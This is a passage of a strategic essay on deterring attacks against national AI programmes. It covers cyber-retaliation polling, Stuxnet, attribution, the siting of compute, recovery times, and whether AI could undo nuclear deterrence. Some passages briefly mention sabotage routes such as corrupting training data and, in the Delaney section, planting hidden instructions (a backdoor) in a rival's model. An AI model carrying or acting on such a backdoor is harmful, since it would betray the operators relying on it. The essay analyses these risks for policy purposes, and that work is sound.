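The means of attack therefore mattered even when the death toll was the same. Kreps and Schneider suggest several explanations. People may struggle to imagine a cyberattack that kills thousands, since none has, or may doubt that anyone can identify the attacker. Deaths from a failed water supply or power grid would also come days later, without the explosions that make an air raid frightening. Still, 42% is a lot of support for bombing another country, and an attacker could not safely assume that a president would ignore it.

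Other studies suggest that what people know about the attacker may matter more than the weapon. *Responding to uncertainty* uses another survey experiment to argue that covertness has the largest effect on whether an attack escalates, because it affects both how certain the attribution is and how soon it comes. *Cyberattacks and public opinion*, an experiment with 2,025 Americans, found that support for retaliation fell as attribution became less certain. Respondents gave allies more benefit of the doubt than they gave rivals. Uncertain attribution would therefore protect China less from American public opinion than from American investigators, and China would be at greater risk if another country framed it.

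Public support for retaliation also depends on the severity of the attack. Kreps and Debak Das, in *Warring from the virtual to the real*, found that American casualties sharply raised support for retaliatory airstrikes. The World's *Ladder theory part II* (2022) describes work by Marcelo Leal and Paul Musgrave, who found that support for harsher responses rose gradually with severity, with no clear line between severe and less severe attacks. People generally preferred a cyber reply. Most voters would probably place a corrupted training run near the low end of severity if it killed nobody, even if it cost a company billions.

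Support for restraint also appears when people have milder options. *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (The Monkey Cage, 2018) reports an experiment with 800 people in which about 52% chose to de-escalate, 30% chose a minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18% preferred offensive escalation. *Hacking back may be less risky than we thought* (Marks, 2019) describes research finding that states very rarely escalate a cyber conflict, let alone turn it into a conventional one. A rare exception came in 2019, when Israel bombed a building that it said housed Hamas hackers, but Israel was already in an armed conflict with Hamas, which was far weaker.

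More recent public opinion looks less restrained. In February 2026, Politico's *Top NATO allies believe cyberattacks on hospitals are an act of war* reported a poll of the United States, Canada, France, Germany and Britain. Most respondents, including 73% in Canada, agreed that a cyberattack that shut down hospitals or power grids was an act of war. However, people who call an attack an act of war would not necessarily vote to go to war over it, and NATO governments have responded cautiously to such attacks.

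All of this is indirect evidence about what a president would do. *Wargames as Data* (2023) warns that survey experiments are short, often leave out the elites who would make the decision, and tend to capture people's ideals better than their behaviour. Such experiments also leave out the other side's next move. The historical record is also a limited guide, because attackers have so far chosen fairly mild attacks.

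Officials may be no more predictable than voters. Harding, Dickson and Pusztaszeri ran wargames for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and concluded in *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War* that American policymakers had no coherent framework for thinking about cyber conflict. In one game, described in The Republic of Agora's copy of the report (2025), China had ordered a quarantine of Taiwan, and then a cyberattack on a Chicago water plant poisoned thousands of people. Intelligence agencies suspected China but had low confidence. A Chinese planner would find the American response just as hard to predict.

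### Stuxnet and the Iranian attacks that followed

The closest precedent for secretly sabotaging an AI programme is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Carnegie Endowment's *Understanding Cyber Conflict* describes it as preventive force and estimates that it destroyed perhaps as many as a thousand centrifuges in late 2009 and early 2010. For more than a year the Iranians blamed faulty parts, incompetent engineers or saboteurs on their staff. Iran did not retaliate during that time because it did not know it was under cyberattack.

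In 2010 the worm spread beyond Natanz, and European security researchers found it and worked out its purpose. That November, President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad admitted that software had damaged some centrifuges. In June 2012 *The New York Times* reported that the United States and Israel were responsible. According to The Intercept's *NSA Claims Iran Learned from Western Cyberattacks* (2015), the same report described how President Obama went ahead despite worrying that any American acknowledgement would help other countries, terrorists or hackers justify attacks of their own.

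Iran retaliated mainly against companies. In 2016 the United States charged seven Iranians with attacks that knocked the websites of American banks and other companies offline. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Charges Against Seven Iranians* alleges that they attacked 46 companies on more than 176 days, at times cut off hundreds of thousands of customers, and cost the banks tens of millions of dollars. It also accuses one of them of breaking into the control system of a small dam in New York state. He might have been able to move the sluice gate had it not been disconnected for maintenance.

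The bank attacks were probably retaliation for Stuxnet, but this is not certain. *Iran Current Topics, Interaction with GCHQ*, a secret NSA memo of April 2013 leaked by Edward Snowden, states that intercepted communications showed the attacks were retaliation for "Western activities against Iran's nuclear sector". That phrase could also cover sanctions and the killing of Iranian scientists. The dates are inconclusive too, because the memo traces the campaign to August 2012, two months after the *Times* report, while American prosecutors allege sporadic attacks from about December 2011 that became almost weekly in September 2012. Iran may have begun the attacks when it only suspected American involvement in Stuxnet, and stepped them up once it felt sure.

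The memo also discusses the attack that destroyed data on tens of thousands of computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco in August 2012. Iran's own oil industry had suffered a similar attack that April, and the NSA thought Iran had learned from it. An attacker that uses a cyberweapon may therefore show its victim how to build one, which is a further long-run disadvantage of attacking.

Washington would almost certainly have gone ahead even if it had foreseen all this. The banks' losses were trivial compared with the danger it saw in an Iranian bomb, and the retaliation came years later. But Stuxnet also supports Mueller's argument about the limits of hidden attacks, because Iran still had thousands of working centrifuges and its enrichment programme continued. China could retaliate far more heavily than Iran could in 2012, so an American planner who expected a similarly mild response to the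 sabotage of Chinese AI would be taking a much greater risk.

About three years after the bank attacks ended, the United States responded with criminal charges. Iran's foreign ministry dismissed the charges, complaining that Washington had provided no "documentary evidence", according to The Iran Primer's *US Indicts Iranians Suspected of Cyberattacks*.

### How better AI changes attack, defence and attribution

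AI models became much better at finding and exploiting software flaws during 2026. This lowers an attacker's cost *c* and raises the chance of success *p*. It also lets smaller states and private groups attempt operations that once needed a large intelligence agency. Brundage warned in the RAND volume in 2025 that AI would make cyber warfare much easier to enter.

Defenders can use the same models to find and repair the flaws first. Fearon reasons that a leap in cyber offence should bring a leap in defence too, but does not know which would gain more if both sides had the technology. The answer may differ between systems. A leading AI company can repair its software quickly, while a power station that supplies it may run equipment that operators can seldom shut down for updates. An attacker may therefore find it easier to cut off a data centre's electricity than to reach the models inside.

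Faster repairs of software flaws also make cyber retaliation less reliable. A government may spend two years preparing a way into its rival's power grid, then lose it in a week because an AI system finds the flaw it depends on and the rival repairs it. The government would then have less to threaten with, and in a crisis it might be tempted to use its remaining access before losing that too.

Fearon also suggests that two countries could become more cautious about starting a war if each suspects that the other has penetrated its military networks. Neither could be sure that a complicated operation would work, and when something failed, it might not know whether to blame the enemy or itself. He adds that the effect would be very different if only one side could find every intrusion in its own networks and disable the other side's systems.

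AI may affect attribution most by increasing the number of suspects. Investigators once treated great technical skill as a sign that a state was involved, but that inference weakens as AI gives more people that skill. In the earlier example, China and Russia were equally active, and traces three times as likely to come from China as from Russia implied a 75% chance that China was responsible. With four other equally active suspects instead of one, each as likely as Russia to leave those traces, the chance falls to 43%. AI can also help attackers imitate someone else's habits, although it helps investigators too, by searching records far faster than people can.

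Washington responded in March 2026 with a tougher national cyber strategy. CSIS's *What Does the New Cyber Strategy Really Mean?* describes it as more robust and aggressive, but notes that it is only four pages long and does not address how to match resources to its goals. Two months earlier, Harding (2026) had told Congress that the government had "no hope of deterring, defending, and responding" until it integrated cyber offence and defence into its national security strategy. A tougher tone may make the United States more likely to respond once it knows who attacked, but it does not help identify the attacker.

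### Better attribution as a deterrent that threatens nobody

Many measures that states take to deter attack also frighten their rivals. For example, missiles meant for retaliation after an attack on data centres could also be used to strike a rival's data centres first. The ability to identify attackers, which Mueller calls "unequivocally desirable", is an exception. It makes retaliation for covert attacks more likely without giving the state that has it a new way to attack anyone. China loses nothing from better American forensics unless it is planning sabotage, and it gains some protection against a third country that tries to frame it.

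For AI programmes, much of this work would be ordinary and would not require access to a rival's networks. Companies could keep secure records of who changed their data, code and equipment, so that they could tell sabotage from a failed experiment. They could also share evidence of intrusions with each other and with the government.

The most convincing evidence of who carried out a cyberattack sometimes comes from breaking into the attacker's networks. In 2015 *The New York Times* reported that American officials had been confident in blaming North Korea for the attack on Sony Pictures partly because the NSA had already broken into North Korean networks. A rival that discovers such an intrusion cannot easily tell whether the intruder is gathering evidence or preparing an attack, so this kind of attribution is more threatening than Mueller's description suggests. The evidence is also hard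 to use in public, because publishing it may reveal how the government got it.

Baliga and his co-authors also question whether better attribution always improves deterrence. In their model, deterrence improves when the defender has fewer false alarms, or detects more attacks without making the attackers harder to identify. Deterrence can weaken when the additional attacks it detects are hard to attribute, or when it seeks too much certainty before acting.

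Better forensics can weaken deterrence. Suppose that in each of 100 similar attacks the evidence gives a 70% chance that China was responsible, and that Washington retaliates whenever the chance is above 60%. Washington retaliates all 100 times, punishing China for the 70 attacks it carried out but also for 30 carried out by someone else. Now suppose that better forensics sort the attacks into 50 with a 90% chance of Chinese guilt and 50 with a 50% chance. Washington retaliates only for the first 50. It wrongly punishes China just 5 times, but China now escapes punishment for 25 of its 70 attacks, and so has more reason to attack.

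The model suggests that a government should decide in advance how to respond to different levels of evidence. Few people would prefer to keep investigators ignorant so that the government could go on punishing the innocent, especially when the suspect has nuclear weapons. Washington might reserve military force for cases of near certainty and use sanctions or limited cyber operations when the evidence is weaker. The best policy in the model may involve responding less after the most ambiguous attacks, rather than being more aggressive in every case. It is toughest on the states that are easiest to deter, which are not necessarily the most aggressive. A state may be easy to deter because its attacks are easy to attribute or because it is especially sensitive to retaliation.

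Any policy of retaliating for cyberattacks depends on evidence that private companies hold. A laboratory that has lost months of work may prefer to tell its investors that an experiment failed rather than that a foreign government broke into its systems. If the laboratory never looks for an intruder, its own government will not know whom to retaliate against.

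## Uncertainty about what a strike would achieve

Attackers are also unsure what a strike would achieve. A satellite can show that missiles have wrecked a data centre, but not whether the victim keeps a copy of its best model elsewhere. Before attacking an AI programme, a government would want to know which computers matter most, who else holds the models and the methods for training them, how quickly the rival could rebuild or rent what it lost, and how close the rival is to AGI. Its beliefs about computers, copies and recovery determine *p*, the chance that a strike works, while its beliefs about the rival's progress determine much of *V*, the loss a successful strike would avert.

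An attacker would find it especially hard to rule out surviving copies of a model. A trained model is a set of files that fits on a few disks, and researchers know much of the method for training the next one. Some of China's best models, including Z.ai's GLM-5.3, are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them, so no strike could destroy every copy. An attack on data centres would mainly slow the training of new models and limit how many copies of existing ones the rival could run.

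### Where the computing power is

The non-profit research institute Epoch AI estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States since 2022, and about 10% in China. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

These companies spread their computers over many sites. Epoch AI's list of large sites links more than a dozen to Google DeepMind alone. It also shows Anthropic using sites owned by Amazon and by SpaceXAI, a competing AI company. An attacker that wanted to stop one laboratory would have to know which sites it was using at the time, and for what.

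Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could perform as many operations per second. The world had about 20 million in May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The largest site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has about 1.5 million. Epoch AI's figures for the five largest sites, all American, add up to 4.9 million. If the United States had 72% of the May total, those sites would hold about a third of American capacity. The true share is probably lower, because the total has grown since May.

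American sites are easy to find. Epoch AI maps them from satellite images, building permits and company announcements, and estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing power on 3 December 2026, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%. A foreign intelligence service could do the same and also use spies and intercepted messages. But even a perfect map of buildings would not show which ones were training the model that mattered. Epoch also estimates a site's size partly from its cooling equipment, and warns that the true cooling capacity can be twice or half its estimate.

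China's computing power is smaller but harder to locate. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, roughly 5% as many as Colossus 2. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The gap between those figures equals about 16 data centres the size of Horinger. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the computing power in China. Some of the evidence comes from trade records. In 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

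Chinese companies also rent computers abroad, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* notes that its totals for China exclude these. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington cannot know how China uses its computing power without something like a rule requiring sellers to verify their customers' identities. It expresses hope that the American government has a credible secret estimate. Without one, an American president could order the destruction of every known large data centre in China and still miss a substantial part of the programme.

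### How long recovery would take

The large data centres that Epoch AI tracks take between just over one year and about 3.6 years to build, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). Epoch AI's *AI data centers* finds that the largest have gone from empty land to operation in under two years. A damaged site might recover sooner, because it may still have its permits, its grid connection and some of its buildings. Epoch assumes that a data centre normally starts operating about 150 days after its roof is finished, while workers install racks, networks and other equipment. That is a rough minimum for refitting a gutted building in peacetime, if the owner can get new chips. It is close to the six months that repairs to the Yandex sites may take.

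The victim does not have to repair the damaged site, however, if new ones are opening elsewhere. Since August 2024 the record for the most computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months. Suppose that a country's total capacity grows at the same rate, and that an attack destroys a share *x* of it. If new sites still open on schedule, the country regains its former capacity after

7 × log₂(1 + *x*) months.

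If the attack also slows construction in proportion, for example by destroying unfinished sites and stocks of chips, recovery takes

7 × log₂(1 / (1 − *x*)) months.

| Share of capacity destroyed | Months to recover if new sites open on schedule | Months to recover if construction slows too |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| One third | 2.9 | 4.1 |
| Half | 4.1 | 7.0 |
| 90% | 6.5 | 23.3 |

Destroying the five largest American sites would therefore set the United States back by about three or four months. A much larger attack could set it back nearly two years, but only if it also crippled construction. These delays also depend on the growth rate, and if capacity doubled every 14 months instead of every seven, every figure in the table would double.

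These delays are about as long as the gap between American and Chinese models. In October 2026 GLM-5.3 was the strongest open-weight model on Epoch's measure of cyber skills, and it performed about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. The gap may be smaller in other fields, and larger if one counts the models that American laboratories have not released. To cancel a lead of six and a half months, China would have to destroy nearly half of American capacity if the attack also slowed construction, and about 90% if it did not. It would also have to keep up its own progress while the United States retaliated.

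The amount of computing power a strike destroys is only a rough guide to how far it would set back AI progress, and could overstate or understate the setback. The leading laboratories use less than half of the world's AI computing power. After an attack, they could rent more from companies that use it for other purposes, or the government could order those companies to hand it over. A laboratory might then be back at work within weeks. But an attacker that knew which few sites were training the most advanced models could do far more harm than those sites' share of computing power suggests, particularly if it killed the people who ran them.

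China would find it harder than the United States to replace computing capacity lost in a strike. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in the supply of semiconductors. If each country destroyed the same share of the other's capacity, China would therefore probably take longer to recover. But the United States is already ahead, so it has less to gain from delaying its rival.

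*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, by Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), gives a rare numerical estimate of the chance that China would carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months. Delaney puts it at about 60% if China expected American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. The figure combines China's willingness to attack with its ability to do damage. IAPS notes that computing power is now centralised and fairly easy to sabotage, but that the United States could move training into hardened underground sites or spread it over many places. Delaney also mentions that China could plant hidden instructions in an American model, or merely claim to have done so, which might make American commanders afraid to use the model even though nothing had been destroyed. China would find the effect of such a claim very hard to predict.

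### How doubt strengthens deterrence

A strike works only if several conditions hold. Suppose an attacker is 80% sure it knows which sites matter, 80% sure it can destroy them, 60% sure that the rival has no usable copies or spare computers elsewhere, and 50% sure that the rival cannot recover before the delay stops mattering. None of these estimates is pessimistic, but if the four conditions are independent, the strike has only a 19% chance of working.

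Such doubt makes the attack easier to deter. In the inequality *pV* > *c* + *qR*, let *V* be 100 and the direct cost *c* be 1. An attacker certain of success would go ahead unless the expected harm from retaliation, *qR*, reached 99. If the chance of success is 19%, an expected harm of just over 18 is enough to deter it. If retaliation would do 100 units of harm, the attacker must therefore believe there is about an 18% chance of it, rather than 99%. A government that could not credibly threaten nuclear war over its data centres might still deter the attack by threatening conventional missile strikes, or even cyber retaliation.

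But the doubt has to lower the attacker's estimate of its chance of success. Making the estimate less certain doesn't affect the decision of a risk-neutral attacker, which cares only about average gains and losses. Suppose such an attacker thinks its chance of success is either 10% or 90%, depending on whether the rival has good backups, and considers both equally likely. The average is 50%, so it acts as if it knew the chance was 50%. With *V* at 42 and an expected cost of 21, striking is worth zero on average whether the attacker knows the chance is 50% or is unsure between 10% and 90%.

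### When the attacker can learn more before striking

This changes if the attacker can find out about the rival's backups before deciding whether to strike. If the rival has none, a strike has a 90% chance of averting a loss of 42, an expected benefit of 37.8. Subtracting the 21 that the attacker loses by striking leaves a gain of 16.8. If the rival has good backups, the attacker calls off the strike and loses nothing. The two cases are equally likely, so investigating before deciding has an expected value of 8.4. An attacker that knew its chance of success was exactly 50% would gain nothing by investigating, so in this case uncertainty makes an eventual strike more attractive.

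Even imperfect intelligence can help the attacker. If its spies are right 80% of the time, a favourable report raises the chance of success to 74%, and the plan is still worth about 5.

But investigating takes time, and the rival may reach its goal or move its computers out of reach before the attacker is ready. The table shows the largest risk of this that an attacker would accept rather than strike at once. In each row, the expected cost is 21 and the attacker again thinks the chance of success is either 10% or 90%.

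| Loss averted by success (*V*) | Value of striking at once | Value of investigating first | Chance of losing the opportunity it would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 0 | 8.4 | Any |
| 50 | 4 | 12 | Up to 67% |
| 100 | 29 | 34.5 | Up to 16% |
| 210 | 84 | 84 | None |

Doubt delays attacks most effectively when the danger of an attack is already low. A government that is only mildly worried has good reason to wait for better information, which gives diplomats time to work. A frightened government has much less reason to wait. At a *V* of 210 or more, a strike is worthwhile even if the rival has good backups, so intelligence about the backups would not change the attacker's decision.

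### Why doubt can lead to more attacks, or larger ones

A low chance of success does not deter an attacker who needs almost no resources and expects to stay hidden. If each attempt to corrupt a rival's training data has a 5% chance of working, and the outcomes are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one of twenty attempts will succeed. This is why Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that denial can deter attacks that require few resources.

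The attempts may not be independent. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the rival checks its data well enough to stop every attempt, and that otherwise each attempt has a 10% chance of success. A single attempt still has a 5% chance of success overall, but the chance that at least one of twenty succeeds is now only 44%. A defender therefore gains more from one safeguard that defeats many kinds of sabotage, such as clean offline copies of its data and code, than one would expect from a single attack's chance of success.

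Doubt about where to aim can produce a wider attack. Suppose a rival has ten large sites and is training its decisive model at one of them. An attacker loses 1 unit in destroying one site and faces a 15% chance of retaliation that does 100 units of harm, for an expected loss of 16. Destroying all ten sites loses it 10 units and carries a 60% chance of retaliation that does 200 units of harm, for an expected loss of 130. An attacker that knows the right site will strike it whenever *V* exceeds 16. If it has to guess, it has a one-in-ten chance of being right, so striking one site is worthwhile only if *V* exceeds 160, whereas striking all ten is worthwhile once *V* exceeds 130. Hiding the decisive site therefore makes an attack much less likely, but any attack that does happen is likely to be a nationwide campaign, the kind most likely to lead to nuclear war.

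Uncertainty about when a rival will reach AGI can lead a government to attack earlier. If the government knew that AGI would arrive in exactly 12 months, it could spend most of a year on negotiations and still attack in time. If AGI were instead equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next 24 months, the average would still be 12 months, but a government that will accept no more than a 10% chance of being too late would have to act within about ten weeks. Growth in the rival's capacity adds to the pressure to attack early. If that capacity doubles every seven months, an attack that could destroy 40% of it today could destroy only 20% seven months from now.

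A losing state may also prefer a gamble to a safer plan with the same average result. Suppose one attack would certainly delay the rival by six months, while another has a 25% chance of delaying it by two years and otherwise does nothing, so that both cause an average delay of six months. A country that needs a full year to catch up would still be behind after the first attack, but would have a one-in-four chance of catching up with the second. Leaders may also be psychologically inclined to gamble. In experiments by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, most people who faced a sure loss preferred to gamble on avoiding it, even when the gamble was slightly worse on average. Leaders who already see their country as losing the race may therefore be less put off by uncertainty than the inequality implies.

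### Attacking without conclusive evidence

An attacker may be unsure whether there is anything to attack. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, point out that most large and rapid shifts in power come from a decision to invest in weapons. Most theories of preventive war assume instead that a rival grows stronger for reasons everyone can see, such as a booming economy. Debs and Monteiro find that if the other side can perfectly observe the decision to arm, peace prevails, because the threat of preventive war is enough to deter a state from arming.

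A state that can invest in new weapons secretly may hope to reveal them only when it is too late for anyone to stop it. Its rivals know this, so they may attack even without conclusive evidence. Debs and Monteiro use the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003 as their example. The invaders feared that Iraq had hidden weapons of mass destruction, but found afterwards that it had no stockpiles.

Debs and Monteiro also conclude that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely states are to launch them against countries that are not arming. A simple example, not taken from their model, shows how this can happen. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a rival has a secret programme, and spies would have a 60% chance of finding proof of a real one. If they find nothing, the chance that the programme exists falls to 29%. Suppose also that *V* is 100, and that an attack would cost 21 and have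 a 90% chance of destroying any programme. Attacking is then worthwhile if the chance of a programme is above 23%, so the government attacks even though it thinks the rival is probably innocent. If the attack had only a 40% chance of working, the government would hold back, because it would need to be at least 53% sure. An effective threat may also deter some states that would otherwise have armed in secret, so more of the suspects would be innocent.

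In this example, the threat of retaliation protects a state that has no programme. If the attacker's expected losses rise from 21 to 60, it has to be 67% sure that the programme exists, even if a strike has a 90% chance of success. Iraq had little power to retaliate against the United States in 2003. China has much more, so fear of its response should make Washington insist on better evidence than it had then.

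The optimistic half of the theory may not carry over to AI. A state that builds data centres in plain view is unlikely to stop because a rival might object, since its businesses run on the same computers. It is also harder for the rival to threaten a nuclear-armed country with preventive war than it was to threaten Iraq. The pessimistic half fits AI rather well, because the decisive step might be a new training method that satellites could not see.

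Other theorists think that uncertainty restrains states more often than this suggests. *Peaceful Uncertainty* presents a model in which states estimate future shifts in power from past and present capabilities, including their own. Fear of a future shift can still cause war, but less often than in models where states know exactly how power will shift. The two theories deal with different kinds of uncertainty. A government that has watched a rival improve steadily for years may attribute one surprisingly advanced AI model partly to luck and revise its forecast only a little, but a government that suspects its rival of hiding a separate programme has no trend on which to base a forecast.

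### The dangerous wait before AGI

Sarah Kreps, in her chapter of the RAND volume, thinks that the years before AGI are more dangerous than its arrival. In what she calls the "pre-AGI zone", governments know that something important is coming but not how far their rivals have got, what they intend or what they would tolerate. She builds on the political scientist Robert Jervis's account of the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes to protect itself frighten another. States that cannot tell defensive measures from offensive ones assume the worst, and attacking before they fall further behind can then seem rational. Her historical example is 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union, each deeply uncertain about the other, went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

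Kreps concludes that moving quickly to AGI might be safer than a long approach with little clarity, as long as the main governments can follow each other's progress. She thinks published test results and rough knowledge of how much computing power each side uses would be enough, without opening laboratories. States could check such claims by tracking chips, auditing hardware and measuring electricity use. She also hopes that AGI would help leaders foresee how a rival would react to sanctions, a blockade or a military move.

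Brundage disagrees with Kreps that a fast race is safer, because companies and countries in a hurry neglect safety and security. Another argument against speed is that a government that expects to lose its chance to strike soon has less reason to investigate first. Kreps's fast race is safer mostly because it is open, and a slow race could be open too. She concedes that openness is hard to arrange. If only one state discloses its progress, it may fall behind, and she suggests that China might see an advantage in secrecy.

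Better information would also calm a rival only if the truth were reassuring. If Fearon is right that AGI would not overturn nuclear deterrence, better information should lower *V* and make attacks less likely. But if a government knew for certain that its rival was three months from a decisive advantage, and knew where the essential computers were, it would no longer have uncertainty as a reason to hesitate. In 2025 Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. If it comes much sooner, the ambiguous period will be shorter than she feared, but governments will have had less time to work out how to monitor each other.

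### Whether a rival could time a strike

A government has to recognise when its rival is close if it is to attack at the right moment. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives several reasons to doubt that it could. Chips and data centres, which outsiders can count, may be poor guides to progress, because a better algorithm or more efficient use of data can advance a programme as much as a new data centre. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model, R1, that had cost far less to develop than comparable American ones, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. Progress may also come in bursts that end before analysts agree on what they saw. It may come from any of a dozen or more laboratories, many of which work at several sites.

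Analysts could overestimate or underestimate a rival's progress. American analysts might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud-computing service and conclude that it was about to build superintelligence. Or they might count the chips correctly but miss a new design that made them far more useful. A government that expects to be ruined if it misses a real superintelligence project will tolerate many false alarms, any one of which could start a war in a crisis.

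Spying can reduce these errors, but AI Frontiers points out that an agent who learns how close a laboratory is to superintelligence can often steal the means of building it too, so the victim cannot treat the intrusion as harmless monitoring. Each side also has reason to spread false information that makes its programme look weaker. Spying is probably easier for China, because security at American laboratories is lax and Chinese counter-intelligence faces few legal limits at home. However, leading Chinese companies publish many of their models, which helps American analysts.

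After the Soviet Union secretly tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, American and British aircraft caught radioactive particles from the explosion on paper filters. Some senior American officials still refused to believe the result until they saw more evidence, according to an article from West Point's Modern War Institute. The article suggests that nothing like those filters is likely to exist for superintelligence. Governments may accept only gradually, after much argument, that a machine is superintelligent. A president who waited for advisers to agree might therefore act far too late, but acting sooner might mean attacking a laboratory that had built nothing unusual.

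IAPS is less pessimistic about how well China could follow American progress. It expects weak American security to let Chinese spies track technical work inside the laboratories, and it thinks a sudden jump in ability is unlikely after years of fairly steady improvement. It thinks the effect of new systems on the balance of power would be harder to judge, because nobody yet knows it and spies therefore cannot discover it. It also notes that the United States could expand its computing power and training runs in small steps, so that no single step would seem to call for an attack. A state that never sees a clear moment to strike may never strike, which would look much like successful deterrence even if fear of retaliation had little to do with it.

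### Showing resilience or hiding it

A defender can exploit the attacker's doubts by making its programme resilient, so that it can keep working or recover quickly after an attack. Spare computers, offline copies of models and data, and practised recovery plans reduce the chance that a strike would achieve much. The defender then has to decide how much of this to reveal.

Resilience deters only if the attacker knows about it. Suppose an attacker thinks a strike has a 60% chance of success, but the victim's secret backups have reduced the true chance to 20%. If success is worth 100 to the attacker (*V*) and its expected losses from striking are 40, it expects a net gain of 20 and goes ahead. At the true odds, it suffers an average net loss of 20, and the victim suffers an attack that a public demonstration of its backups would have prevented. The victim's only benefit from the attacker's mistake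 is a better position once the fighting has begun.

Disclosing everything is also risky, because an attacker could use details of where the backups are and how they work to choose targets and work out how large an attack would have to be. A demonstration may reveal weak points that the attacker had not noticed.

States with nuclear submarines advertise that the submarines exist but hide where they are, and a government could do something similar with AI. It could publish how much spare computing power it has arranged, let foreign observers watch a laboratory switch to backup sites, and announce that copies of important models exist in several countries without saying which buildings hold them. Mueller notes that most measures of this kind, unlike extra missiles, threaten nobody, but he expects private firms to resist them unless they see the need.

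Hidden computers can also alarm a rival because, from outside, an underground data centre built to survive an attack looks much like one built to reach superintelligence in secret. In Debs and Monteiro's theory, secret programmes lead states to attack on thin evidence. A government that wants to hide backups therefore has to persuade its rival that they are backups. It might, for example, let inspectors measure the electricity a hidden site uses, because a site on standby should draw far less power than one training a large model. But this would also reveal the site's location to the inspectors.

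## Whether advanced AI could take away the power to retaliate

A state that loses all its data centres can still destroy the attacker's cities if enough of its missiles and submarines survive. If a rival's advanced AI could take that ability away, a state that expected this would have a reason to attack the rival's AI programme early, while its own arsenal could still deter a heavy response.

*Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) argues that whether AI can break nuclear deterrence matters more than who wins the race to AGI. If nuclear deterrence holds, the winner will not "rule the world", because the losers could still protect their own territory with nuclear threats. The winner would gain most in proxy wars and regional disputes, where such threats are hard to believe. If deterrence fails, the first country with AGI could demand tribute from the others or annex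 large parts of the world, and the others would take great risks to prevent it.

### The cost of disarming a nuclear power

AI might help an attacker find hidden submarines and mobile launchers, disable the systems that carry launch orders, or intercept the missiles that survive the attack. Goldstein and Salib cite Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who expects superintelligent AI to locate an enemy's weapons with sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones.

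Govind Pimpale, who wrote the FAI commentary, makes a more detailed case that does not require superintelligence. He argues that nuclear arsenals have been protected more by the cost of countering them than by physical limits. Engineers already know roughly how to build large networks of surveillance satellites and interceptors, but no country can afford enough of them. He argues that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and build, but only for the leading country. The three methods would also reinforce each other, since missile defences would only have to stop the missiles that the first strike had missed. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, his longer version of the argument, estimates that a country with a sufficient AI lead could be ready to disarm its rivals in two to five years. He thinks only the United States and China could attempt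 it.

Pimpale gives the example of a missile that costs $1 million and an interceptor that costs $10 million. Those prices favour the attacker. They would favour the defender if interceptors cost $100,000 and missiles still cost $1 million, but that would be a hundredfold fall in the price of an interceptor. The tenfold fall that Pimpale forecasts would only make an interceptor as expensive as a missile, and the defender may have to fire several interceptors at each missile.

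Even a tenfold fall in costs would be hard to achieve. Pimpale cites the accounts of two American rocket companies, which spend 28% to 48% of their money on research and development and 21% to 22% on administration and sales. If AI did all of that work for free, production costs would remain, so total costs would fall only by a factor of two or three. To reach a factor of ten, AI would also have to remove about 70% to 80% of production costs. Pimpale thinks large savings are possible there too, because production involves a lot of engineering and some expensive components contain cheap parts. A device that measures which way a satellite is facing can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand.

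Progress in AI may bring forward the date when it could take away the power to retaliate. Pimpale expected AI to complete multi-day tasks independently in the early 2030s, but it can already do so for some software work. However, Pimpale's plan needs about 100,000 interceptors in space, and factories and launch sites may not speed up as much as AI.

### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

In *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, Bracken (2026) claims that AI, combined with drones, space sensors and hacked phones, can already track moving targets that used to be safe, including submarines and many missiles. He compares this to car insurers' phone apps, which can detect from driving style whether a parent or a teenager is at the wheel. But drivers install these apps voluntarily to get a discount, and a missile crew could avoid being tracked through its phones by leaving them behind.

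Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told Luisa Rodriguez in a November 2025 podcast interview that they think AI is well suited to finding mobile launchers, because the United States probably collects more images and signals than its analysts can examine. AI could greatly reduce the area an attacker has to search. The other side could respond cheaply by covering roads with netting, building decoys, and moving launchers at night or under cloud.

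Submarines are harder to find. Seawater blocks radar and distorts sound, and nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. Each may carry up to 200 warheads, so missing even one could be disastrous for the attacker.

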